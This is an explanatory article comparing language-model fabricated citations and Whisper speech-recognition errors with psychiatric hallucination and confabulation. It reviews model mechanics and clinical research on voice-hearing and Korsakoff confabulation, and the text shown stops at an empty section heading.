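# Do AI systems hallucinate or confabulate? The 2026 argument about language-model and speech-recognition errors

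## The article's claims and the two kinds of system it compares

Large language models (LLMs), which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded sound into text; Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a widely used example. Both sometimes produce fluent text that is false or unsupported by the input, which computer scientists call a hallucination. In psychiatry, the word has a narrower meaning, an experience that resembles perception but has no corresponding external stimulus. Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for a false account that someone gives without intending to deceive or recognising that it is false.

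During a 2025 study, an AI system generated a reference to a nonexistent article, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions". The reference named J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz as authors and placed the article in volume 18 of the Annual Review of Clinical Psychology, published in 2022. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in Nature (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), examined each part of the reference. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the two co-authors have published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's real ones but leads to no publication.

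The second case is a recording in which a speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran it through Whisper in April 2023. The transcript had a roughly correct sentence about bread and butter, followed by an instruction to combine softened butter "in a large mixing bowl". In May, Whisper produced the same first sentence from the recording but followed it with text about dipping sticks in egg wash.

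In "Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?", De Boer, Ciampelli, Hailemariam, Koops and Sommer argue that the reference and the cooking instruction are different kinds of error. They compare the chatbot's error to confabulation and the speech recogniser's error to hallucination. The article appeared in June 2026 in the journal NPP–Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience. It is a Perspective, a format in which authors argue from existing work, and it reports no new experiment. The account of its claims given here follows a description published on 11 June 2026 by News-Medical, a health-news site.

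### How a language model produces text

A language model, in the technical sense, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for" as their example. Given those five words, their model returns a probability of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

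The software turns the probabilities into text by sampling. It draws one word at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44 times in 100. It then adds the word to the input and runs the model again. After "So long and thanks for all", the probability of "the" is .77 and that of "your" is .17. The chance of drawing "all" and then "the" is therefore .44 × .77, or about .34. A chatbot produces its whole answer by repeating these steps. A wrong word early in an answer stays in both the answer and the input, so the later words have to fit it.

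The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. They adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin list three further stages, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The weights cannot store most of the training text word for word. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per weight.

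A language model needs no separate mechanism to answer questions, because web pages often have an answer after a question. "Charles" is therefore a very probable continuation of "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", and "Darwin" is a very probable continuation of "Charles". A request for a reference works the same way, with a surname leading to a likely co-author and then to a likely title and journal. If the reference was common in the training text, the probable continuation is usually correct. If it was rare or absent, the same procedure still produces text in the form of a reference, and the Schleider example looks very much like a case of this.

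Some evidence fits this account. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for six literature reviews on mental disorders and checked all 176 references. They could not trace 35 of them to any real publication. The share was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, and 28% and 29% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, which have smaller ones. The study covered only six reviews from one model and did not examine the training text. Invented references have also appeared in published research. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and his group at Columbia University found them in one of every 2,828 papers in the biomedical index PubMed in 2023 and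 one of every 458 in 2025.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors arise because developers fit the model to the overall distribution of language, not because it generates text word by word. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that the paper's mathematical analysis of the errors does not depend on next-word prediction.

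### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced Whisper, describes how the system transcribes a recording. The software processes the sound in 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. It computes a new column for every 10 milliseconds of sound, so one segment becomes about 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network called the encoder turns the table into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the sound. A second network, the decoder, then produces the transcript one token at a time.

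The decoder closely resembles a chatbot's model. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model", and *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) gives the probability of its next token as

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

Here $y_i$ is the next token, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens the decoder has already produced, $h$ is the encoded sound, and $c$ is a set of prompt tokens that specify things like the language and the task. The expression for a chatbot formally differs only in leaving out $h$, with $c$ standing for the user's prompt.

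OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet. The decoder learned which words go with which sounds, and also which words tend to appear in transcripts. Radford and colleagues report that, because many transcripts included the speaker's name, early versions of Whisper added plausible names to their output. These names were almost always wrong, since half a minute of speech seldom reveals who is talking. The decoder produced a likely name without enough evidence in the audio, much as an LLM produces a likely co-author. Further training on transcripts without speaker names corrected the problem.

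The training data also included segments with no speech, for which the correct output was a special no-speech marker. Whisper can therefore detect when nobody is talking, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone was not reliable enough. They added a second check based on the average probability the model assigned to its own text.

A similar check determines when the software adds randomness. For long recordings, it first picks the most probable tokens, without random sampling. If their average log probability falls below −1 (a probability of about .37 per token), or if the text is too repetitive, it tries again with more randomness. This may be why Koenecke and colleagues got transcripts mentioning a mixing bowl in April and egg wash in May, even with the randomness setting at zero. They themselves suspect that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling.

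### What each system has as input when it errs

The two systems differ most clearly in what they have to work from when they make an error. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, all wrong, and none gave the correct year. The question contained a name but nothing from which a chatbot could work out the title. Whisper always has a recording, which a person can play and compare with the transcript.

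| System | Input | What the input settles | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three chatbots (Kalai and colleagues) | A question about the title of a dissertation | Nothing about the title | Three different wrong titles |
| DeepSeek-V3, an LLM (Kalai and colleagues) | A question about how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" | The answer, which is one | "2" or "3" in ten trials |
| Whisper (Koenecke and colleagues) | A recording of one short sentence | The whole transcript | The sentence, slightly wrong, and an invented cooking step |

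The case is clearer still for recordings without speech, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text produced from them as hallucination. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech, and Whisper produced sentences from such audio. The fault may also spread to newer recognisers such as Distil-Whisper, which developers trained on Whisper's transcripts. Speech researchers sometimes distinguish this type of error from those of LLMs. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), for example, leaves the "general falsehoods" of language models for a separate discussion.

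The DeepSeek row in the table shows that the distinction between the two kinds of system is not a sharp one. The question contained everything needed for a correct answer, and the LLM still got it wrong. The same can happen when a user gives a chatbot a document to summarise. Computer scientists call errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic hallucinations, and errors that contradict the training data or the outside world extrinsic ones. The comparison with confabulation fits extrinsic errors best, because the model has no source in the prompt to work from.

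Whisper, a speech-recognition system, can also behave like a language model. Koenecke and colleagues found that recordings with invented text tended to have a larger share of time without speech, and they suspect that long pauses leave the system working from background noise. During a pause, the encoded sound contains little information about words, but the decoder can still continue from the transcript so far. One of their recordings breaks off at "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper's transcript continues with "Thank you for watching!", a common ending for online videos that doesn't fit the story.

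### The claims

As News-Medical reported them, the claims of de Boer and her co-authors are these:

1. The false statements of LLMs fill gaps with plausible material, and in this they resemble confabulation.
2. The invented words of speech recognisers depart from a signal that the system has received, and in this they are closer to hallucination.
3. Both likenesses are functional. Neither implies that the software has experiences.
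4. The mechanisms differ, so a likeness in function does not establish a common cause.
5. Psychiatry and AI research can learn from each other's work on such errors.

The article claims a functional likeness between Whisper and a patient who hallucinates. Two things are functionally alike when they relate inputs to outputs in the same way. Whisper's "Thank you for watching!" and a patient's report of a voice in a silent room are alike in this sense, since each presents words that nobody spoke. An experiential likeness concerns what an episode is like for the one who has it. Two patients who each hear a voice in a silent room may share one, because there is something it is like for each of them to hear it. The article does not claim an experiential likeness between Whisper and a patient.

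This restriction is sensible, but it weakens the comparison with hallucination more than the comparison with confabulation. Confabulation mainly concerns what a person says and how it relates to the facts, and much of that applies to a chatbot's output, although the requirement that the speaker not recognise the account as false is harder to apply. The clinical definition of hallucination centres on experience. Without experience, the definition covers any output that does not match the input, which includes a great many errors, such as ordinary mishearings.

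One common objection therefore does not count against the article. Kalai and colleagues remark that the errors of language models differ "fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", which is true and which de Boer and her co-authors can accept. A functional objection would be stronger, and findings by Whisper's developers could support one. Radford and colleagues distinguish perception-related errors, such as confusing words that sound alike, from the more persistent errors that remained as the models grew. The persistent errors include transcripts with no relation to the audio, and Radford and colleagues attribute them to a mixture of causes, including the known failings of language models. If they are right, the errors that the article likens to hallucination arise partly in the component of Whisper that most resembles a chatbot.

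## What a hallucination is in people

The clinical idea of hallucination is about 200 years old. Waters and Fernyhough (2016), in *Hallucinations*, trace it to Esquirol, who wrote of a person's conviction of perceiving a sensation "for which there is no external object". The psychologists Slade and Bentall later gave a more exact definition, which *Synesthesia, at and near its borders* quotes. They define a hallucination as an experience resembling perception that meets three conditions:

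- It occurs "in the absence of appropriate stimulus".
- It has the full force of the corresponding real perception.
- The person cannot control it directly and voluntarily.

For hallucinations of sight, *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum* adds that the person must be fully conscious. These conditions separate hallucination from illusion, imagery and dreaming, although some cases near each boundary are hard to classify.

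### The boundaries of the definition

An illusion is a misperception of something real. *Hallucinations* (1908), an article in The Hospital, gives the example of a person looking into an empty street. Seeing a black object go past when nothing is there is a hallucination, while seeing a black dog when a piece of black cloth blows past is an illusion.

Someone who hears their name in the sound of running water is hearing a real noise, which suggests an illusion, but the noise contains no name. Researchers use the term pareidolia for finding a meaningful pattern in an ambiguous stimulus, such as a face in the clouds. According to *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases*, research on Lewy body disease, a cause of dementia, can class pareidolia as a "minor hallucination". Hearing the water normally and a voice as well is much closer to a hallucination than hearing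 part of the water's noise as a name.

Mishearing is the everyday form of illusion for speech, as when a passer-by hears their own name in something a stranger said. Batkovskyte, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) created a case that is harder to classify in *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*. They turned spoken words into bands of noise and, for half of the words, swapped the high-frequency and low-frequency patterns, which made those words impossible to understand. They asked 92 people whether each sound contained a word. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about unusual perceptions were worse at telling the two kinds of sound apart. With the clearest sounds, they also leaned towards answering that a word was present. A person who hears a word in a swapped recording is responding to a sound that came from a word, but nobody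 could recover the word from it, so the phrase "appropriate stimulus" does not settle whether this is mishearing or hallucination.

Hallucinations differ from mental imagery in control, since people can usually start and stop imagining a tune. *Hearing voices and other altered perceptual experiences* (Toh, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes some mediums and spiritualists who practise in order to hear voices. These voices can still meet the definition of hallucination if the practice only makes them more likely, because the control is then indirect. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* discusses the view of some philosophers that hallucinations are mental images that people have lost control of, which would make the difference one of degree.

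Dreams do not count as hallucinations if the definition requires full consciousness. Voices that people hear while falling asleep or waking up are a less clear case. Baumeister, Sedgwick and colleagues (2017), in *Auditory verbal hallucinations and continuum models of psychosis*, mention them among the passing hallucinations of healthy people, while Toh and colleagues left them out of their review.

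A person can hallucinate without having a delusion, which is a false belief. Some people with hearing loss hear voices or music and know that the sounds are not real. In *Reducing the Emotionality of Auditory Hallucination Memories*, seven of 33 patients who heard voices were convinced that they produced the voices themselves, and ten were certain that the voices had an external cause. All these people count as hallucinating because the definition concerns what a person perceives and, unlike the definition of confabulation, does not require the person to be fooled.

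The requirement that the experience resemble perception is also looser than it seems. *Visual Hallucinations in the Psychosis Spectrum* requires a visual hallucination to appear in external space. Applied to voices, this rule would exclude a large share of cases. *The impact of religiosity, anxiety and depression on proneness to auditory hallucinations* describes a survey of 198 psychiatric patients in which 47% heard voices inside the head and 38% heard them outside it. Toh and colleagues also cite people who describe their voices as "soundless".

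### Hearing voices

Auditory verbal hallucinations, in which a person hears a voice when no one is speaking, affect about 60–80% of people with schizophrenia. *Time varying dynamics of hallucinations in clinical and non-clinical voice-hearers* gives this figure and reports that around 10% of the general population hear such a voice at some point. Only 1–2% regularly hear complex voices, such as those that speak in full sentences. Toh and colleagues report rates of 11–63% in bipolar disorder, 5–40% in major depression and 13–50% among bereaved people. The ranges are wide partly because researchers use different definitions and questionnaires.

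Clinicians cannot tell from the voices alone whether a person has schizophrenia. Waters and Fernyhough reviewed 43 articles that compared hallucinations in schizophrenia with those in other groups. Of the 21 features they examined, only the typical age of onset, 18 to 24, was unique to schizophrenia.

Hostile content is common, occurring in 60% of cases in schizophrenia and 43–53% in non-clinical groups, according to Waters and Fernyhough. These figures are fairly close, but they do not measure how much of what each person hears is hostile. Of the 33 patients mentioned above, 21 found more than half of the content unpleasant, including ten who found all of it unpleasant. By contrast, Baumeister and colleagues cite a sample of healthy voice-hearers in which 71% had never heard a negative voice.

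*A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* reports that voices in psychotic disorders usually use simple language and repeat single words or phrases as accusations, commands or abuse. We know less about how common this repetition is, because Waters and Fernyhough did not include it among the 21 features they compared. Of the 33 patients, 17 heard voices continuously or almost continuously.

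Baumeister and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of healthy voice-hearers, people who hear voices but have no need for care. Many of the studies compared them with patients:

| Feature | Healthy voice-hearers compared with patients | Studies with this result |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | No significant difference | 8 of 11 |
| Location, inside or outside the head | No difference | 9 of 10 |
| Age when voices began | Younger | 5 of 6 |
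| Frequency | Less frequent | 14 of 15 |
| Duration | Shorter | 8 of 10 |
| Negative content | Less | 14 of 14 |
| Control over the voices | More | 10 of 12 |
| Distress | Little or none, or less than in patients | 23 of 23 |

The result for distress is nearly true by definition, because the review included only studies of people whose voices did not distress them. The 36 studies are also not fully independent, since 17 drew on one group of participants in Utrecht. Even so, the similarity in loudness and location suggests that a person's need for care depends less on how closely a voice resembles a real one than on what it says, how often it comes and whether the person can control it.

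### Inner speech that seems to come from outside

One account of these voices starts from inner speech, the silent talking people do in their heads. When a person speaks aloud, motor areas of the brain send a copy of the command to auditory areas. This signal, the corollary discharge, prepares the auditory areas for the sound, so they respond less strongly than they would to the same sound from another source. *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations* explains how a failure of this signal could produce a voice, since people may then perceive sounds they make themselves much as they perceive external ones. To explain voices in silence, the account must also assume that inner speech is a kind of action with its own corollary discharge.

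In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in patients. Participants watched a moving line that showed them exactly when to say "ba" or "bi" silently. At that moment they heard one of the two syllables through headphones, and it matched the silent one only some of the time. In other blocks of trials they only listened. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the N1, an early brain response that is larger for louder sounds.

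In 43 healthy participants, the N1 was smaller when the silent and real syllables matched than when they differed or when the person only listened. In 55 patients who currently heard voices, a match instead made the N1 larger. In 44 patients who did not currently hear voices, a match made no significant difference compared with listening alone. Across both patient groups, people with worse hallucinations tended to have a larger response to matching syllables, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.22.

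These results support the account because inner speech affected hearing differently in people who hear voices, but they do not show that this difference causes the voices. The experiment measured responses to real syllables, and patients without current voices also differed from healthy participants. Among those patients, the 28 who had heard voices in the past did not differ significantly from the 15 who never had, although both groups were small.

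The account also has to explain what the voices say. Many patients attribute their voices to someone else because the words are so unlike their own thoughts. A missing signal could explain why inner speech seems foreign, but not why it is so repetitive and abusive. *Investigating the lateralisation of experimentally induced auditory verbal hallucinations* likewise concludes that inner speech cannot fully explain the experience.

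### Expectations that outweigh the evidence

The other main account, predictive processing, treats perception as inference. The brain combines what it expects, its prior, with sensory evidence, and the person perceives the most probable cause of that evidence. A hallucination occurs when the prior has too much influence. This account has more in common with Whisper, whose decoder also combines expectations with a sound signal.

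Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Written in odds, it is

$$\frac{P(\text{voice}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{no voice}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{voice})}{P(\text{no voice})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{voice})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{no voice})}$$

Suppose a person hears a murmur that is twice as likely when someone is speaking as when nobody is. If the person thought a voice unlikely beforehand, with prior odds of 1:4, the murmur raises the odds to 2:4, a probability of 1/3, so the better conclusion is that nobody spoke. If the prior odds were 4:1, the same murmur raises them to 8:1, a probability of 8/9, and the person hears a voice.

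The murmur is a real sound, so this example is strictly closer to an illusion. Silence is evidence against a voice. Suppose silence is eight times as likely when nobody is speaking, so the evidence is 1:8. Even with prior odds of 4:1 in favour of a voice, the result is 4:8, and the person correctly hears nothing. A stronger prior of 16:1 would give 2:1 in favour of a voice. Prior odds of 4:1 would also give 2:1 if the brain gave the silence too little weight and treated it as evidence of only 1:2.

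| Prior odds of a voice | Evidence | Resulting odds | Probability of a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | Murmur, 2:1 | 1:2 | 1/3 |
| 4:1 | Murmur, 2:1 | 8:1 | 8/9 |
| 4:1 | Silence, 1:8 | 1:2 | 1/3 |
| 16:1 | Silence, 1:8 | 2:1 | 2/3 |
| 4:1 | Silence with too little weight, 1:2 | 2:1 | 2/3 |

*Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (Benrimoh, Parr and colleagues, 2018) describes how a person can be too confident in a prior expectation or give too little weight to evidence of silence. In both cases the person relies too much on expectation, so a false report of a voice does not by itself show which occurred.

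### The conditioned-hallucination experiment

*Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (Powers, Mathys and Corlett, 2017) tested the account by giving people a new expectation. Participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers first measured how loud the tone had to be for each person to detect it. They then ran 12 blocks of 30 trials. Early on, the checkerboard usually came with a tone the person could just detect, so people learned to expect the two together. Later trials more often had a fainter tone or none. Participants pressed a button to report whether they heard a tone and held it down longer if they were more confident. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

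The study had four groups, which made it possible to separate hearing voices from being ill:

| | Heard voices | Did not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
| No diagnosed illness | 15 | 15 |

All four groups reported some tones that were not there. The two groups who heard voices in daily life reported them more often, whether or not they had a diagnosis, and were more confident in these false reports. The groups detected the tone at similar rates when it was at their threshold, and differed only when it was absent or very faint, as the theory predicts.

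Powers and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers. One parameter, ν, is the weight of the prior relative to the sensory evidence, with 1 meaning equal weight. Estimates of ν were higher in people who heard voices, again regardless of diagnosis. Participants diagnosed with a psychotic illness were slower to recognise that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing, whether or not they heard voices.

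An unsure participant may press the button without hearing a tone, guessing that one came with the checkerboard. Powers and colleagues report two findings against this explanation. Brain areas that respond to tones were more active during false reports than when participants correctly reported no tone. In the model, the groups differed in the part that represents perception but not in the part that represents the choice of answer. These findings make pure guessing less likely, but they are not conclusive, because imagining a sound can also activate auditory areas.

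### Later results and criticism

Other studies have found the same pattern, including in people who are not ill. *Modeling perception and behavior in individuals at clinical high risk for psychosis* (Kafadar, Mittal and colleagues, 2020) found signs of overly strong priors in people at high risk of psychosis, both in this task and in one with distorted speech.

The largest recent test suggests that the effect is small in the general population. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (Martin, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered online version with 447 people, which used pictures of spiders or flowers instead of a checkerboard. Participants who were more prone to hallucination reported more tones that were not there, and their priors had more weight in the model. But the standardised coefficients were only about 0.15 and 0.13,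 and their confidence intervals began at about 0.03. The 2017 study found much clearer differences, perhaps partly because it compared small groups chosen by whether they heard voices every day.

The source of an expectation may matter as well as its strength. In a second experiment, Batkovskyte and colleagues gave 98 participants a distorted word and either asked them to guess it or showed them a written suggestion. The researchers arranged the later sounds so that guesses and suggestions were equally reliable. People more prone to hallucination held on to their own wrong guesses longer but made less use of correct suggestions. If a strong expectation of any kind were enough, they should have relied more on both.

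Another criticism concerns learning. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, a 2025 modelling paper, points out that a person who begins a task expecting too many signals, but learns normally, should gradually correct the mistake. But patients with hallucinations keep reporting too many signals even when the true rate stays constant, so a strong initial expectation cannot be the whole explanation. Something must also keep the expectation from changing.

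The two main accounts may conflict. A corollary discharge is itself a prediction of how one's own speech will sound, so its failure looks like a prior that is too weak. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found evidence for both weak and strong priors in hallucination. Leptourgos and Corlett propose a way to reconcile them. When the brain fails to suppress signals from its own activity, it may compensate by relying more on its expectations about the outside world. Whitford and colleagues consider this plausible, but their experiment did not test it directly.

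## What confabulation is in people

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who had been in a London hospital for about ten weeks when an interviewer asked how long he had been there. C said two days, and added that he had come several times before on "previous projects". He said that he had worked with chickens, sorting and weighing them, and that the hospital was near the coast of Essex. On other occasions he said that he had been an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had actually held 30 years earlier. He also said that he never saw his brother because the brother had emigrated, although the brother visited him every week.

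C had Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe loss of memory caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking. Other abilities suffer much less. C's IQ was 90, down from an estimated 101 before his illness. In a structured interview about his life, he scored 21 out of 21 for facts about his childhood and zero for recent facts.

Patients like C often mistake a habit for a particular event, answering a question about yesterday with something they used to do every day. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) report that patients in hospital may say they went to work or had dinner at home "as usual".

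### The boundaries of the definition

Clinicians have no agreed definition of confabulation, as *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* points out. Berlyne's 1972 definition, which Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) quote in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, is "falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness" in a person whose amnesia has a physical cause. Dalla Barba and La Corte's wider definition covers statements and actions that unintentionally conflict with a person's history, background, or present or future situation, so it includes false plans and does not require amnesia. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), who apply the term to LLMs in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, define it more briefly as a false memory that is not meant to deceive.

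People who confabulate, unlike people who lie, don't intend to deceive. In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch uses the phrase "honest lying" and gives the example of HW, a 61-year-old man with damage to the frontal lobes. HW said that he had been married for four months and that he had four children, the eldest aged 32. He laughed at the combination and explained that he and his wife had adopted the children. He had been married for over 30 years, but when the interviewer told him so, he found it "very strange".

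Someone who guesses knows that the answer may be wrong. However, one of Schnider and colleagues' patients recalled many words that were not on the list he had learned, and he seemed convinced that they had been there. Another invented unrealistic plans for the day whenever someone asked. Her behaviour never showed whether she believed them, but the researchers still described the plans as confabulated.

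Healthy people misremember too, for instance when they try to put yesterday's events in order. Moscovitch regards confabulation as an exaggerated form of this, which appears when brain damage affects the processes that reconstruct memories. Confabulations are usually ordinary. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome who said that her illness began with a sore throat, that she couldn't go to school and that her mother called the doctor. She was 67, but a listener who didn't know her age would have had no reason to doubt her. Dalla Barba and La Corte also cite research in which bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5% of confabulations.

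Confabulations seldom share a theme, and patients tend not to care much about them, whereas people with delusions often defend an elaborate system of beliefs. According to Moscovitch, some patients keep to the story when corrected and others drop it at once, with equal indifference. But a patient who is acting on a confabulation can be hard to stop.

A person's report alone may not show whether they hallucinated or confabulated. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, and describe in detail a visitor who is not there. Moscovitch counts this as confabulation. If they had a visual experience of the visitor, it would also be a hallucination.

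### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Psychiatrists have long divided confabulations into two kinds. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the division to Bonhoeffer, who in 1901 separated dream-like inventions from stories that seem to cover an embarrassing lapse of memory. In 1972 Berlyne contrasted "fantastic" confabulations with "momentary" ones, which draw on real memories and are given in answer to questions. In 1987 Kopelman introduced the terms now in use, spontaneous and provoked, which distinguish confabulations by whether something prompted them. A spontaneous confabulation need not be fantastic.

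Schnider and colleagues concluded that spontaneous and provoked confabulation are separate disorders, rather than more and less severe forms of one, because each can occur without the other. They studied 16 patients with severe amnesia and measured provoked confabulation by the number of wrong words each patient produced when recalling a list. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a confabulation, because an examiner can never be sure of not having prompted a story. Six patients had, including a woman who packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed she had to feed her little boy, although her children were adults. She produced no wrong words in the list test. Another woman never confabulated in conversation but produced 37 wrong words, compared with an average of about one in healthy people.

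"Provoked" confabulation has come to mean both wrong words in a memory test and false answers to questions. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) measured the two separately in 29 patients with amnesia and found no significant correlation between them. A patient may recall a word list without adding wrong words and still give a false account of yesterday.

A chatbot produces text only in response to a prompt, so its closest human counterpart is a patient who gives false answers to questions, which is called momentary confabulation. Researchers understand the causes of spontaneous confabulation better, but findings about it may not apply to chatbots. The two forms also differ in how long they last. Kopelman reports that spontaneous confabulation usually fades within nine months to three years, or sooner, while half the Korsakoff patients in one of his studies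 still showed momentary confabulation.

### Do patients fill gaps in memory?

The oldest explanation of confabulation is that patients invent memories to fill gaps. The comparison with LLMs depends on this explanation more than on any other, since de Boer and her co-authors say that patients and LLMs both fill gaps with plausible material. Psychiatrists have often added a motive, the wish to avoid embarrassment. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual included gap-filling in its definition of confabulation.

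Schnider and colleagues tested whether confabulating patients tend to fill gaps in memory. They asked 30 questions, 15 of them about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "Where is Premont?" Nobody can remember these things, so patients who tend to fill gaps should answer more of those 15 questions than other people do.

| Group | People tested | Fake questions answered, mean | Median |
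|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Other patients with amnesia | 10 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Healthy participants | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The differences between the groups were not significant, and nine of the 15 patients answered no fake questions. Patients who produced more wrong words in the list test did not answer significantly more fake questions either. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the spontaneous confabulators' mean was four times that of the healthy participants, and a study with five such patients could easily miss a real difference. In a separate test, however, the researchers showed patients a long series of pictures or made-up words and asked which ones had appeared before, and some of the confabulating patients did as well as healthy people. These patients had stored the information, so they did not have the gap that the explanation requires.

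Nahum and colleagues later used the same fake questions and found more support for the gap-filling explanation. Patients who answered more of the fake questions also gave more false answers on a questionnaire about their lives and general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers concluded that a tendency to fill gaps contributes to this form of confabulation, but not to the form that patients act on.

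That conclusion looks fragile given the individual scores in the paper. Fifteen patients completed both sets of questions, and only four answered any fake question. The man with the highest score on both sets was also the study's only fantastic confabulator. He said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. Without him, the correlation drops to about 0.30, which is too small to mean much among 14 patients.

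Moscovitch gives gap-filling a limited role. He calls HW's claim to have been married for four months a primary confabulation. He calls the adoption story a secondary one, which HW produced to reconcile that claim with having grown children. A wish to resolve the contradiction may explain the adoption story, but not the original claim of four months.

Gap-filling has not held up well as a general theory of confabulation. *Confabulations (II)*, a review of the explanations, calls the early models based on a need to fill gaps "outdated". It is still fair to say that patients often report something plausible, such as an old routine, in place of a memory they cannot retrieve. But this weaker claim does not explain why a patient who says "I don't know" to a question about Princess Lolita gives a confident answer to one about yesterday.

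### Memories that do not belong to the present

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tries to explain why old memories seem current. Everyone has thoughts of former jobs and homes. He proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, normally marks the ones that have nothing to do with the present. Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that it does this 200–300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person recognises what the memory is. If this marking fails, any memory can feel like a fact about today. One of his patients, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced she worked at the clinic and had patients to see.

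The main test of this theory comes from the 1996 study. Patients saw 120 drawings, one after another, with some drawings appearing several times, and said whether they had already seen each one. An hour later they did a second run with the same set of drawings, and the researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repeats within the second. By then every drawing was familiar, so a patient had to judge whether the familiarity came from the present run. The score was the increase in false alarms relative to hits,

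$$\frac{F_2}{H_2}-\frac{F_1}{H_1}$$

where $F$ is the number of new drawings that the patient called repeats, $H$ is the number of repeats the patient recognised, and the subscripts give the run. Someone with 4 false alarms and 40 hits in the first run, and 18 false alarms and 36 hits in the second, would score 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy participant. Research on brain damage rarely separates groups this cleanly, although these groups were small. Nahum and colleagues found a similar difference in 2012. The ten patients who acted on their confabulations had a mean score of 0.52, and the others had a mean of 0.18. Nahum and colleagues also had patients predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. When the disk did not appear on the expected face, patients should have switched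 to the other one. Those who acted on their confabulations failed to switch 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. This fits Schnider's view that such patients do not learn when something they expect fails to happen, as when the psychiatrist never found her patients.

Schnider's theory explains false answers to questions less well. In the 2012 study, the drawing test correlated with false answers about patients' own lives and circumstances, but not significantly with false answers about general knowledge. A test of mental flexibility, in which patients join numbers and letters alternately, predicted both better. The theory is therefore best supported in patients who act on false memories, and these patients least resemble a chatbot answering a question.

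### Failed search and checking

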